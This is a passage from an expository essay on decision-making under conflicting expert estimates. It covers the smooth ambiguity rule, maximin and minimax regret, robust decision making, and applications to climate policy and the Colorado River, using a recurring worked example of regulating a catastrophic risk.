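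Doubling did well because a large majority of the experts thought it had a good chance of bringing the cost below 7.5 cents, where the large gains begin. The experts disagreed less about future costs when spending was higher, but their disagreement mattered more because benefits rise steeply below 8 cents. This is why the gap between the best and worst cases is widest for doubling.

The result held for many subsets of the panel, but three of the 14 experts gave very different estimates. When only their estimates were used, the 50% increase was usually the best choice and doubling never was. The result therefore depends on keeping those three from dominating, which limiting b ensures. It would be worth asking what they knew or assumed before overriding them.

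Athanassoglou and Bosetti also report an anonymous referee's warning about their method. Suppose one expert says the water in a container is freezing and another says it is boiling, and one of them must be right. If b is small, every permitted weighting of their views implies tepid water, so the decision maker prepares for a condition both experts rule out. Athanassoglou and Bosetti recommend either setting b high enough to include each expert's unmixed view or using a different method.

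This danger is mild in the worked case because testing duties are the best option at 3% and the second best at both 0.1% and 25%. They are a reasonable compromise even if no expert accepts the average of 9.4%. The danger would be serious if a middle option were useless under every view, as a half-built flood barrier might be. A simple check is to compare the recommended option with the others under each view separately before trusting a result based on averages.

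### The smooth ambiguity rule

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, offer a rule that uses all the views and lets the decision maker choose how much to dislike disagreement between them. For losses, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the expected loss of an option under each view.
2. Apply a function φ that makes large expected losses count more than in proportion, such as squaring.
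3. Multiply each result by the weight of its view, and add them up.
4. Repeat for the other options and choose the one with the lowest total.

In symbols, the government minimises w₁φ(L₁) + w₂φ(L₂) + … + wₙφ(Lₙ), where L₁ to Lₙ are the expected losses of the option under the n views. If φ is a straight line, this is the ordinary weighted average. The more steeply φ bends upwards, the more the result depends on the worst views.

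With equal weights and squares, testing duties score (10.5² + 25² + 135²)/3 = 6,320, slightly lower, and so better, than strict limits at 6,693. No new rules score 21,134. With cubes, strict limits score lowest. Taking the square root or cube root makes the scores easier to read by converting them back into ordinary units. Each converted score is the expected loss that would be equally bad if all the views agreed on it.

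| Function φ | No new rules | Testing duties | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss itself | 93.7 | **56.8** | 78.7 |
| Square | 145.4 | **79.5** | 81.8 |
| Cube | 173.4 | 93.8 | **84.9** |
| Very high powers (limit) | 250 | 135 | **110** |

The last row is maximin, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as an extreme case of their model, in which ambiguity aversion is infinite. The choice changes at a power of just under 2.2.

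The weights matter more under this rule than in a plain average. With squares, and with the two lower views sharing the remaining weight equally, strict limits become the best choice once the 25% view has more than about 37% of the weight, compared with about 64% in the plain average. Equal weighting gives that view 33%, so testing duties win only narrowly, and a small increase in the view's weight could make strict limits the best choice.

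Powers also have a technical weakness, because the ranking they give can depend on where the scale starts. Suppose the government adds a fixed cost of 100 to every option, perhaps for a new agency it must fund whatever it decides. With cubes, testing duties then beat strict limits, although the risk has not changed. An exponential function avoids this. Klibanoff and colleagues derive it as the case of constant ambiguity aversion, and for losses it is φ(L) = e^(aL), where a larger a means more aversion. In the worked case, the government would choose testing duties if a is below about 0.016 and strict limits if it is higher, with or without the extra 100.

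### Who sets the weights and the aversion parameter

The smooth rule's main attraction is that it separates beliefs from attitudes. The weights represent how credible the decision maker finds each view. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks several experts about a venture's chance of success, gets different answers, and already has an opinion of each expert's credibility. The manager might think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but trust this guess less than a known 20% chance in a lottery. The curve of φ represents the extra caution that results from this lower trust.

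Maximin mixes a decision maker's beliefs with their attitude to ambiguity. Suppose one government uses all three views and another leaves out the 25% view. The second government may have found a fault in the expert's reasoning, or it may be bolder, and an observer who saw only the two sets could not tell which. Klibanoff and colleagues make this criticism of the whole multiple-prior approach. They add that if the set contains only beliefs, the rule can describe only people with the most extreme aversion to ambiguity.

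This separation suggests that different people should set the weights and the aversion parameter. The weights depend on evidence, so technical advisers can propose them and reviewers can challenge them. The aversion parameter reflects how much a society should give up to avoid depending on one expert being right. Choosing it is a political decision, even though it looks like a calculation, so it should be made by ministers or legislators, who are accountable for the result, rather than by advisers.

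Officials are unlikely to have an opinion about which power to use, but they could answer a simpler question. Suppose two equally credible experts disagree about a policy, one expecting no loss and the other a loss of 100. What loss, if both experts agreed on it, would be just as bad? An answer of 50 means no ambiguity aversion, about 71 corresponds to squaring the experts' estimates, and about 79 to cubing them. It would be sensible to ask several people and report which options rank best across the range of their answers.

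The weights may be harder to pin down than the example of the manager suggests. In theory, a person reveals them by betting on which view is correct, but a bet about a catastrophe that happens once or never may be impossible to settle. Theorists have also argued over whether the model separates beliefs from attitudes. The economist Larry Epstein raised objections in 2010, using thought experiments like Ellsberg's. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply in the journal *Econometrica*, argues that the model handles these cases without difficulty and that they show some of its advantages over maximin. Because the weights remain a judgment, a government should test other values for them.

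Experiments show that ambiguity aversion is common. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people often stuck to their choices in Ellsberg's problems even after someone had pointed out the conflict with Savage's principle. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, contrast this with the Allais paradox, where people often change their minds once they understand their mistake. On conflicting experts in particular, Athanassoglou and Bosetti cite a 2012 experiment by Aurélien Baillon, Laure Cabantous and Peter Wakker as a sign that laboratory subjects reason in line with models of ambiguity aversion when expert judgments are inconclusive.

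It isn't clear how far this carries over to policymakers. People in a laboratory bet for small prizes of their own, whereas ministers decide for other people and have to explain their decisions afterwards. This could make ministers more or less averse to ambiguity. They might be more averse, for example, if they expect more blame for ignoring a warning than for imposing an unnecessary cost. Even solid evidence of how ministers behave wouldn't show that they should behave that way, and some decision theorists regard any ambiguity aversion as an error.

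### Rival estimates of climate sensitivity

Millner and colleagues tested how much the smooth rule matters for climate policy, focusing on climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They took 20 published probability distributions for it, based on different climate models, statistical methods and data. They gave each distribution the same weight because nobody had a good way to rank them. The estimates were not independent of each other, and the historical temperature record could not serve as a neutral test because researchers had already used it to produce the estimates.

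They put these distributions into DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the economy and the climate, and compared two fixed policies, business as usual and emission cuts designed to hold carbon dioxide at twice its pre-industrial level. For each policy, they found the constant level of consumption per person that would be equally good, and they measured the benefit of the cuts as the percentage increase in that level. The study shows how ambiguity aversion changes the value of a given policy, but it doesn't calculate how much the best level of emission cuts would change.

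The aversion parameter, ξ, ranged from 0 upwards, with 10 as the main case for an ambiguity-averse planner. Christian Gollier and Johannes Gierlinger had earlier found values from 5 to 10 plausible, based on laboratory experiments. These values correspond to powers of 6 to 11 in the four steps above, far higher than the power at which the worked case switches to strict limits. But a government couldn't simply copy them, because they apply to a measure of the whole world's welfare, where the proportional differences between views can be much smaller.

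The effect of ξ depended almost entirely on the damage function, the formula that converts warming into economic losses. Millner and colleagues used two functions that both put the loss from 2.5 °C of warming at 1.7% of world output. At 5 °C, however, the standard DICE function gives a loss of 6.5%, while a steeper function by the economist Martin Weitzman gives 25%.

Ambiguity aversion hardly changed the value of cutting emissions with the standard function. With the steep function and a low discount rate, raising ambiguity aversion from zero to ξ = 10 increased the gain from the cuts from about 20% to about 45%. Ambiguity aversion then mattered about as much as the standard parameter for both risk aversion and how consumption is shared between generations, a parameter economists have studied far more.

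The 20 distributions differ most in the probabilities they give to very high sensitivity. If even extreme warming does little economic damage, these differences barely affect expected welfare, so a planner's aversion to disagreement matters little. If damages are steep, the same differences create large gaps in expected welfare. As ξ increases, the distributions with the lowest expected welfare gain influence until the worst one dominates.

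Similarly, if a catastrophe in the worked case caused a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, the three estimates of its probability would be just as far apart, but the smooth rule with squares would favour having no new rules. Even maximin would recommend only testing duties, whose worst expected loss would be 22.5, compared with 25 for no new rules and 65 for strict limits.

This result is awkward for anyone who hopes a decision rule can make up for poor evidence. Millner and colleagues had credible probability estimates for climate sensitivity, but for damage at 5 °C or more they had little beyond extrapolation, and they describe the usual formula as "essentially unsupported by data of any sort". The conclusion therefore depended most on the choice between two damage formulas, and the planner's set of views didn't include that disagreement.

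Millner and colleagues also found that ambiguity aversion moves a planner towards policies whose expected results differ less between views. It therefore increases emission cuts if the cuts help most under the views with the worst expected results. In the worked case, the gap between the highest and lowest expected loss is 249 for no new rules, 124.5 for testing duties and 49.8 for strict limits, so greater aversion favours stricter regulation.

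Aversion to ambiguity can favor smaller emission cuts if experts also disagree about what the cuts would cost. Millner and colleagues expected this to matter little for the climate, since even very expensive cuts would cost far less than warming under a very high sensitivity. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* later applied the smooth rule with ambiguous costs as well. In its results, aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity and damage leads to larger cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of cutting emissions leads to smaller ones. The optimal cut can fall to zero if the decision maker believes that others have overstated climate change or its damage. The links the decision maker sees between these uncertainties can also strengthen or cancel their effects.

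The government in the worked case would face the same problem if its experts disagreed about the cost of strict limits. So far they have all put it at 60. Suppose one credible expert thought it could be 90, and the government could not rule out that this expert and the one who estimated 25% were both right. The worst expected loss of strict limits would rise from 110 to 140, above the 135 for testing duties, so maximin would recommend testing duties instead.

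## Minimising the largest regret

Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, so it selected strict limits in the worked case. If the sceptic is right, strict limits cost 59.2 more than having no new rules, but maximin does not count that waste. In 1951 Leonard Savage described a rule that includes it in the calculation.

Regret is how much worse an option does under a view than the best option available under that view. To apply minimax regret, the government takes four steps:

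1. Find the option with the lowest expected loss under each view.
2. Subtract that loss from the expected loss of every option under the same view.
3. Note each option's largest regret.
4. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

In symbols, the regret of option a under view p is

R(a, p) = L(a, p) − min L(b, p), taking the minimum over all available options b,

and the government chooses the a with the smallest max R(a, p) over the set S. In the worked case the lowest losses are 1, 25 and 110, which gives these regrets:

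| Option | View of 0.1% | View of 3% | View of 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 5 | 140 | 140 |
| Testing duties | 9.5 | 0 | 25 | **25** |
| Strict limits | 59.2 | 41 | 0 | 59.2 |

Testing duties have the smallest maximum regret, since they are never more than 25 worse than the best choice. The 140 is the regret from neglect if the most alarmed expert is right, and the 59.2 is the regret from needless caution if the sceptic is right. Adding mixtures of the views would not change the result, because an option's regret is always largest at one end of the range.

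Regret is also unaffected by losses that no policy can change. Zachary (2016) points out in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* that adding the same loss to every option under one view can change the maximin choice but not the regrets. Suppose the sceptic also expects a recession that will add 300 to the loss whatever the government does. The highest expected losses become 301 for no new rules, 310.5 for testing duties and 360.2 for strict limits, so the maximin choice is now no new rules. The regrets in the table stay the same.

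In this calculation, "regret" means a loss that the public would bear. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) objects that sparing decision makers discomfort is not a sound basis for a decision, which is a fair complaint about regret as an emotion but does not apply here. Its criticism of deliberately avoiding probabilities is harder to answer, because the rule treats the 0.1% and 25% views alike, however weak the evidence for either.

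### Manski's case for the rule

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) considers what to do when several theories are consistent with the data and credible assumptions. Scientists often pick one of them, perhaps the simplest. Manski knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler theories are more likely to be true, and no argument that choosing theories this way leads to good decisions. He would keep all the theories and choose a policy that does reasonably well under each.

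His method for finding what remains possible is called partial identification. Suppose a hospital follows 100 patients, of whom 40 recover, 40 do not, and 20 lose touch. The recovery rate is between 40% and 60%. Following a million patients would not narrow this range if a fifth of them still lost touch. Researchers usually assume that the missing patients resemble the others, which gives exactly 50%, but patients may have stopped coming because they recovered or because they became too ill.

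Researchers can then add assumptions one at a time and see how much each narrows the range. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records separately put survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If their patients are alike, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. Manski warns that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

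A government facing divided experts can exclude an estimate that falls outside the range consistent with the data, but it cannot dismiss one inside that range on the data alone. Its own choices can also keep the range wide. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* notes that what policymakers can learn depends on what they do, so conflicting economic views can each remain consistent with the data.

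Manski compares the decision rules using two medical treatments. Suppose survival is between 50% and 60% with treatment A and between 40% and 90% with treatment B. Maximin selects A because its lowest possible survival rate is higher. But A's survival rate could be up to 40 percentage points below B's (90 minus 50), while B's could be at most 20 points below A's (60 minus 40), so minimax regret selects B.

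If the planner can divide patients between the treatments, minimax regret gives B to a share equal to

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)],

where L and U are the lowest and highest possible survival rates. Here that is two thirds. The largest possible regret falls to 13.3 points, whichever treatment proves better. Maximin would still give everyone A. A doctor can treat patients differently more easily than a government can apply two national laws at once, although regional trials come close.

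Manski argues persuasively for keeping several theories, but his argument gives less support to using regret to choose among policies afterwards. He accepts that maximin and expected-value reasoning can also be reasonable, and that nobody can call a policy optimal while the theories disagree about which policy is best. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, give another reason to prefer regret. In their model, a person learns from data of unknown quality. Under maximin, the person ignores the data because in the worst case they are worthless. Regret also includes the loss from ignoring data that turn out to be informative.

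### Climate models and discount rates

Manski has applied the rule to climate policy with Stephen DeCanio and Alan Sanstad. Their earlier study compared policies under six climate models. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) added seven discount rates from 1% to 7%. A discount rate sets how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future, so a low rate favours early and large emission cuts.

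The researchers found the best path of emission cuts for each of the 42 combinations of six models and seven discount rates, and added a policy of no cuts, making 43 policies. They repeated the regret calculation for nine pairs of assumptions about the cost of cuts and the damage from warming. Every time, the policy with the smallest maximum regret was one designed for a 2% discount rate. Under that policy, peak warming stayed less than 2°C above the 1900–10 level in seven of the nine cases, and exceeded that limit only when cuts were most expensive.

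Part of the dispute over discount rates is about values, such as how much weight to give future generations. DeCanio and colleagues see minimax regret as a way to build consensus, because it limits how far the policy can fall short by anyone's standards. But the views do not have equal influence. In one example, at a 5% rate, climate change costs 0.79% of the present value of future world output without any cuts and 0.51% with the best cuts. At a 1% rate, the figures are 42.02% and 3.51%. The regret from doing nothing is over a hundred times larger at 1%, which probably explains why the rule's result is near the low end of the range of rates. Someone who thinks 1% is indefensible has good reason to dispute the range before accepting the result.

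### One hundred models of climate and economy

The broadest recent application is Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, from July. They built 100 model structures by combining five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions, and five models of damage from warming. They treated each structure as a possible state of the world, and did the following:

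1. For each structure, they found the path of carbon dioxide cuts with the highest expected welfare, averaging over uncertain parameters within that structure. This produced 100 candidate policies.
2. They ran every policy in every structure, which gave a table of 10,000 results.
3. In each structure, they subtracted each policy's welfare from that of the policy designed for it.
4. They picked the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the 100 structures.

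The winning policy reaches full decarbonisation in 2050 and removes carbon dioxide from the air after that. About 80% of the candidates decarbonise later than 2050, and 30% later than 2100. Under the winning policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C above pre-industrial levels and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C, depending on which structure is right. Across all 10,000 combinations, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C at most.

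Rennels and colleagues compared policies that emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much with policies that emitted 500 billion tonnes too little, relative to the best path for each structure. Average regret was about four times as high for emitting too much, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high.

The damage models account for much of this asymmetry. In most of them, warming reduces output in a given year but the loss does not carry over to the next. In the model based on 2015 work by Marshall Burke and colleagues, warming slows economic growth, so losses accumulate. The highest regrets come from weak policies if this model is right, and they also depend on the scenario for growth and emissions. Over centuries, this model gives cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland gains of thousands of times their baseline output, so the researchers capped gains at 500% of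 baseline.

Rennels and colleagues treated costs much more narrowly. Both cost models come from the same version of DICE and differ mainly in whether net removal of carbon dioxide becomes possible after 2050 or after 2100. The researchers acknowledge this and attribute it to a shortage of usable alternatives. A model in which rapid cuts caused lasting economic harm could have raised the regret from cutting too much. The policies also never adjust as people learn more. A higher discount rate generally made the policies less strict, but the asymmetry and the preference for rapid cuts remained.

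Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy that does best on average when all 100 structures have equal weight, and it decarbonises nearly thirty years later than the minimax regret policy. They attribute the minimax regret policy's faster cuts to the shift from maximising expected outcomes to avoiding regret. One of their own checks complicates this explanation, because the candidate with the lowest average regret also decarbonised in 2050, although it delayed net removal by several decades.

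With equal weights, average regret ranks any fixed list of policies in the same order as average welfare, because the two measures differ only by a constant. The policy with the lowest average regret among the 100 candidates must therefore also have the highest average welfare among them. The equal-weight policy was not one of the 100, because the researchers found it through a separate search, so some of the thirty-year gap may come from comparing different lists of policies.

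### How an unchosen option can change the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available, even if nobody chooses it. Suppose an official in the worked case proposes a ban that costs 70 and removes all the risk. Its expected loss is 70 under every view. This is the lowest loss of any option under the 25% view, so the other options' regrets rise under that view.

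| Option | View of 0.1% | View of 3% | View of 25% | Largest regret | Largest regret without the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 5 | 180 | 180 | 140 |
| Testing duties | 9.5 | 0 | 65 | 65 | **25** |
| Strict limits | 59.2 | 41 | 40 | **59.2** | 59.2 |
| Ban | 69 | 45 | 0 | 69 | not available |

The choice changes from testing duties to strict limits, even though the government does not adopt the ban and no expert has changed an estimate. Strict limits win only when all the options are compared together, and would lose a direct comparison with either testing duties or the ban.

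Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that this problem affects nearly every rule based on regret. Changing the cost of a third option under one view can raise or lower the regrets of the other two by the same amount. To always keep those two in the same order, a rule must depend only on the differences between their regrets under each view. They show that the only continuous rules that do this and never reward higher regret are weighted averages with fixed weights. Using such a rule is the same as minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities.

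Firms could also exploit the problem. In one example, a planner considers projects X, Y and Z in three scenarios. If only X and Y are available, minimax regret selects both, but if Z is also available, it selects only Y. A competitor could therefore deprive the firm behind X of its contract by proposing Z, even though the planner never builds Z.

In an earlier paper, Manski replies that a decision maker needs to choose well only from the options they actually face, and that consistency across hypothetical sets of options has no value in itself. This argument works for a patient choosing between two available drugs, but it works less well for a government, which draws up its own list of options, often with help from people who care about the result.

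A second reply is that most additions do no harm. Anderson and Zachary cite conditions by the economist Jörg Stoye that lead to minimax regret. One condition is that a new option cannot change the choice among the old ones if, under each view, some existing option does at least as well, even if that option differs from view to view. Adding the ban considered earlier, which cost 150 and removed nine tenths of the risk, would not change the other options' regrets. So nobody can manipulate the result by adding options that are never best.

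A defender could also say that the ban matters because it shows what the government would be giving up. If the 25% view is right, testing duties are 65 worse than the ban. That justifies giving testing duties a higher regret, but it does not justify choosing strict limits. With the ban available, strict limits are not the best option at any probability of catastrophe. A lottery with a 40% chance of testing duties and a 60% chance of the ban has an expected loss 14 lower than strict limits, whatever the true probability. Strict limits therefore fail the test of E-admissibility. A government that applied this test first would remove them and return to testing duties, whose largest regret is 65, against 69 for the ban.

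Screening in this way helps but does not remove the dependence on the menu. If ministers then struck "no new rules" off the list as politically impossible, the ban's largest regret would fall to 59.5 and the ban would beat testing duties, though neither policy had changed.

Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, since a single extreme proposal has less influence on the median. In the worked case, this favours testing duties with or without the ban. Proposing several near-copies of one option could still shift the median, so this version needs a fixed menu of options too.

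A government that wants to use minimax regret should therefore settle the menu before it collects estimates:

- List only policies that it has the legal power and practical ability to adopt, and decide whether doing nothing is one of them.
- Set a closing date for proposals, and give reasons for any later addition or removal.
- Remove options that are not best under any view or mixture of views.
- Repeat the calculation without each unchosen option, and publish any change in the result.

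### When one extreme view still decides

Minimax regret and maximin always agree if the best available option has the same expected loss under every view, because regret is then the loss minus a constant. They can also agree because one view is extreme enough. With the original three options and the lowest estimate held at 0.1%, minimax regret favours testing duties when the highest estimate is between 3.9% and 36.4%, and strict limits above that. Maximin switches to strict limits at 16.7%. Minimax regret is less sensitive to the most alarmed expert, but a high enough estimate still determines the choice.

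The views in the middle often have no effect. For example, removing the 3% view leaves every option's largest regret unchanged. But removing the 25% view changes the choice to the option of no new rules, because its largest regret is then 5, compared with 9.5 for testing duties.

Britain's electricity planners use minimax regret, under the name "Least Worst Regret", to recommend how much generating capacity to secure. For the winter of 2019–20 they compared 19 scenarios, valuing each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000 and each megawatt of new capacity at £49,000. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios alone gave the same answer, 47.8 gigawatts, as all 19. The other 17 could have changed without affecting the answer, provided none became more extreme than those two. Zachary had already proved that the two most extreme scenarios determine the answer whenever the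 decision is a single quantity and costs curve upwards on both sides of the best level.

The planners still use the rule, but they now adjust its result. Britain's Panel of Technical Experts (2025), which reviews the recommendation, supported adding a risk premium, which the panel calls "ad hoc". The Panel of Technical Experts (2026) supported the premium again, explaining that the regret calculation now includes fewer scenarios because the planners rely more on simulations of random risks.

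Anderson and Zachary propose the more systematic remedy of restricting the probabilities that scenarios can have, for example by requiring an extreme scenario to be less likely than the central scenario it is a variant of. The cap on any one view's weight works similarly. If no view in the worked case can have more than half the weight, the worst weighted average of regrets is 17.3 for testing duties, 50.1 for strict limits and 72.5 for no new rules. Adding the ban that costs 70 raises the figure for testing duties to 37.3, but they remain the best option.

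## Testing policies across many possible futures

Maximin and minimax regret both rank a fixed list of options, and one extreme estimate can decide the result. Robust decision making uses similar calculations to improve the options. Analysts test each option against many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and use what they find to revise it.

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the 1980s its researchers debated whether combat simulations were useful if nobody could trust their predictions. One answer was that a model can show what follows from an assumption, even if it can't show which assumption is right. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) applied this idea to sustainable development under deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on the right model or its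 probabilities.

### From agreed goals to a revised policy

A conventional analysis settles the probabilities first and then ranks the options. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* gives an example in which analysts made all their judgements about probability at the start. The calculation then went against an early upgrade, because its expected cost was higher than that of not upgrading. Robust decision making leaves the probabilities until last, since people who disagree about the future may still agree on what to do. It has five steps:

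1. The parties agree on their goals, the options, the uncertain factors, and a model that connects them. They don't have to agree on how likely anything is.
2. Analysts run every option through many combinations of assumptions, often thousands.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate failures from successes. This step is known as scenario discovery.
4. The parties revise the options and test them again.
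5. Analysts show the trade-offs that remain, and the parties choose.

A common algorithm for the third step searches for a "box", a set of ranges on a few factors, that contains many failures and few successes. A box's coverage is the percentage of all failures that fall inside it, and its density is the percentage of futures inside it in which the option fails.

The worked case has so far assumed that testing duties halve the risk. Suppose the government now lets the share of risk removed vary from 10% to 90%, and the risk itself from 0.1% to 25%, with the combinations evenly spaced. It counts testing duties as a failure if their regret is above 20. They fail in about a fifth of the futures. One simple box consists of the futures in which testing removes less than 40% of the risk and the risk is above 15%. Testing duties fail in 97% of the futures in this box (its density), and the box contains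 71% of all the failures (its coverage).

| Share of risk that testing duties remove | Risk at which they are the best option | Risk above which their regret exceeds 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% to 16.7% | 23.3% |
| 30% | 3.3% to 10% | 14% |
| 10% | never | 10% |

If testing duties halve the risk of catastrophe, they fail only when that risk is close to the top of the range. If they remove less than about 13% of it, they are never the best option, whichever expert is right about the probability of catastrophe. The case for testing duties therefore depends heavily on their effectiveness, which a survey covering only the probability of catastrophe would not measure. The Delphi panel did estimate how far mitigation would reduce each risk, but for a broad bundle of measures rather than for any particular policy.

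This suggests enforcing the testing duties more strictly. Suppose that would raise their cost from 10 to 15 and the share of risk they remove from 50% to 60%. If the stricter version replaced the old one, its largest regret across the three views would be 14.4, down from 25. The government might learn more from a trial of the tests than from another round of probability estimates.

### Measures of robustness

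Analysts have to define what counts as failure before they can look for it. A satisficing measure counts how often an option is good enough, for example by keeping its loss below a ceiling. Robust decision making often applies the same idea to regret by counting the futures in which an option's regret is acceptable. Unlike minimax regret, this count does not depend on the single worst case.

The best option can depend on the measure used, even with the same numbers. The table shows the range of risk over which each option in the worked case is good enough, assuming as before that testing duties halve the risk.

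| Definition of good enough | No new rules | Testing duties | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of 20 or less | up to 6% | **up to 23.3%** | 10% and above |
| Expected loss of 100 or less | up to 10% | up to 18% | **up to 20%** |
| Expected loss of 50 or less | up to 5% | **up to 8%** | never |

Strict limits meet a ceiling of 100 across the widest range of futures, but they never meet a ceiling of 50 because they cost 60 before any harm occurs. Real applications have the same problem. In 2016 Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti reported that different robustness measures can rank the same strategies differently.

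Yes-or-no measures also lose information. Slides on the Colorado River from a California water modelling forum, CWEMF (2024), define robustness by whether the outcome in each future is favourable. If the ceiling is 100, such a measure treats an expected loss of 101 the same as one of 250. The government should probably choose its measure in the first step, before anyone has seen the results, and report a second measure too.

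### Plans that change with the evidence

Revision often produces an adaptive plan, which has a first step, signposts to monitor, triggers, and next steps prepared in advance. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which the next step begins. *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty* describes a related method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, in which planners draw up and compare alternative sequences of decisions in advance. For each measure, they ask when it would stop meeting the goal and which other measures would still be available then. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* discusses ongoing work to combine the two methods.

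In the worked case, the government could begin with testing duties and prepare a law that would impose strict limits if agreed evidence put the risk above 16.7%. Suppose the 25% view is right, the costs and the risk are spread evenly over the period, and the evidence arrives halfway through. The expected loss is 122.5, compared with 135 for testing duties throughout, and regret falls from 25 to 12.5. If the evidence never arrives, the plan does no better than testing duties alone.

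The right trigger depends on whether the government can still avoid the cost of testing and on how much risk testing removes. The figure of 16.7% assumes that the government stops paying for testing duties once strict limits replace them. If it has already spent the 10, it should compare 500p with 60 + 200p, and the trigger rises to 20%. If testing removes only 30% of the risk, the trigger falls to 10%.

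A harder problem is that the trigger is a probability, and the experts disagree about it. A water manager can measure the level of a reservoir, but the government would need its experts to agree in advance on observations that would justify the move, such as a specified failure in a safety test. No trigger will help if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself.

### The Colorado River

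The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states, and Mexico also depends on it. In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began studying whether it could meet the states' needs over the next 50 years. They used robust decision making to look for weaknesses and test responses.

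Analysts combined past flows, reconstructions of ancient flows and climate projections with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operation, producing 23,508 futures. They then simulated the river and its reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060. One goal was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Under existing management, the lower states were vulnerable if the long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) and flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Such conditions had occurred in the historical record.

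The analysts next tested four packages of measures. In the model, a manager checked the levels of the two main reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years, and adopted the next measure on a list whenever these fell below certain thresholds. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year but protected the lake less well. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012) report in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* that some measures were consistently effective, including urban and agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination.

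In follow-up work, Evan Bloom compared these adaptive plans with fixed ones. He measured a plan's regret as the extra water it would have needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Continuing existing management had high regret in dry futures, while adopting every measure at once did badly in wet ones because much of the investment was unnecessary. Adaptive plans were more balanced, but they still invested too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, because past flows are a poor guide to future ones.

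Bloom also modelled how quickly a planner would learn, starting from a 50% probability of declining supply, 25% of severe decline, and 25% of anything else. In one future where the decline really was severe, the planner had ruled out "anything else" by 2040 but still could not be sure how severe the decline was. Even with good signposts, a dispute may therefore take decades to settle. Bloom also found that if the probability of severe decline is about 30%, all the measures in the study together are likely to be insufficient, and the region would need larger changes, such as water markets or new pricing.

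The states and the Bureau of Reclamation went on to develop the study's least-regret measures, and the bureau used the same family of methods for the river's operating rules after 2026. In its draft environmental statement of January 2026, the bureau said that scientists had not agreed on how to assign probabilities to future streamflow. It instead tested how broad a range of flows each alternative could handle and which flows would make it fail, according to its *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026). For the final statement, modellers simulated every alternative on 400 possible sequences of streamflow (RiverWare, 2026). The bureau's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise storage.

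The analysis did not produce agreement among the states. Part of their dispute is about who should give up water, and better knowledge of the risks can't settle that. In August 2026 the federal government finalised its plan without a deal between the states (Winslow, 2026, *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*). The plan sets rules for 2027 and 2028 within a ten-year framework for later guidelines (U.S. Department of the Interior, 2026, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*). This looks like an adaptive plan, although one would also expect short-term rules when negotiations fail.

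It is much harder to say whether the method improved outcomes, because nobody can observe how the river would have fared under a conventional plan. Laboratory evaluations and some field trials of robust decision making have examined its tools and how people use them. One partial check is that the 2012 study identified long droughts as a main weakness, and *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes the continuing drought as unexpectedly long and severe. But that drought had begun before the study, and its severity doesn't show that the recommended measures helped.

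### Three worldviews and a lake

The Colorado study analysed many interests in one model. Lempert and Turner (2020) went further in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*. They invented a community beside a lake that too much pollution can tip into a degraded state, and considered it from three worldviews: egalitarian, hierarchical and individualist. These come from cultural theory, which links people's beliefs about nature and risk to the kind of social order they favour. Each worldview had its own goals, approach to regulation and assumptions about the lake.

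For the hierarchical and individualist worldviews, regulation responded to events. Its level was

b × (x − x*) + c × W,

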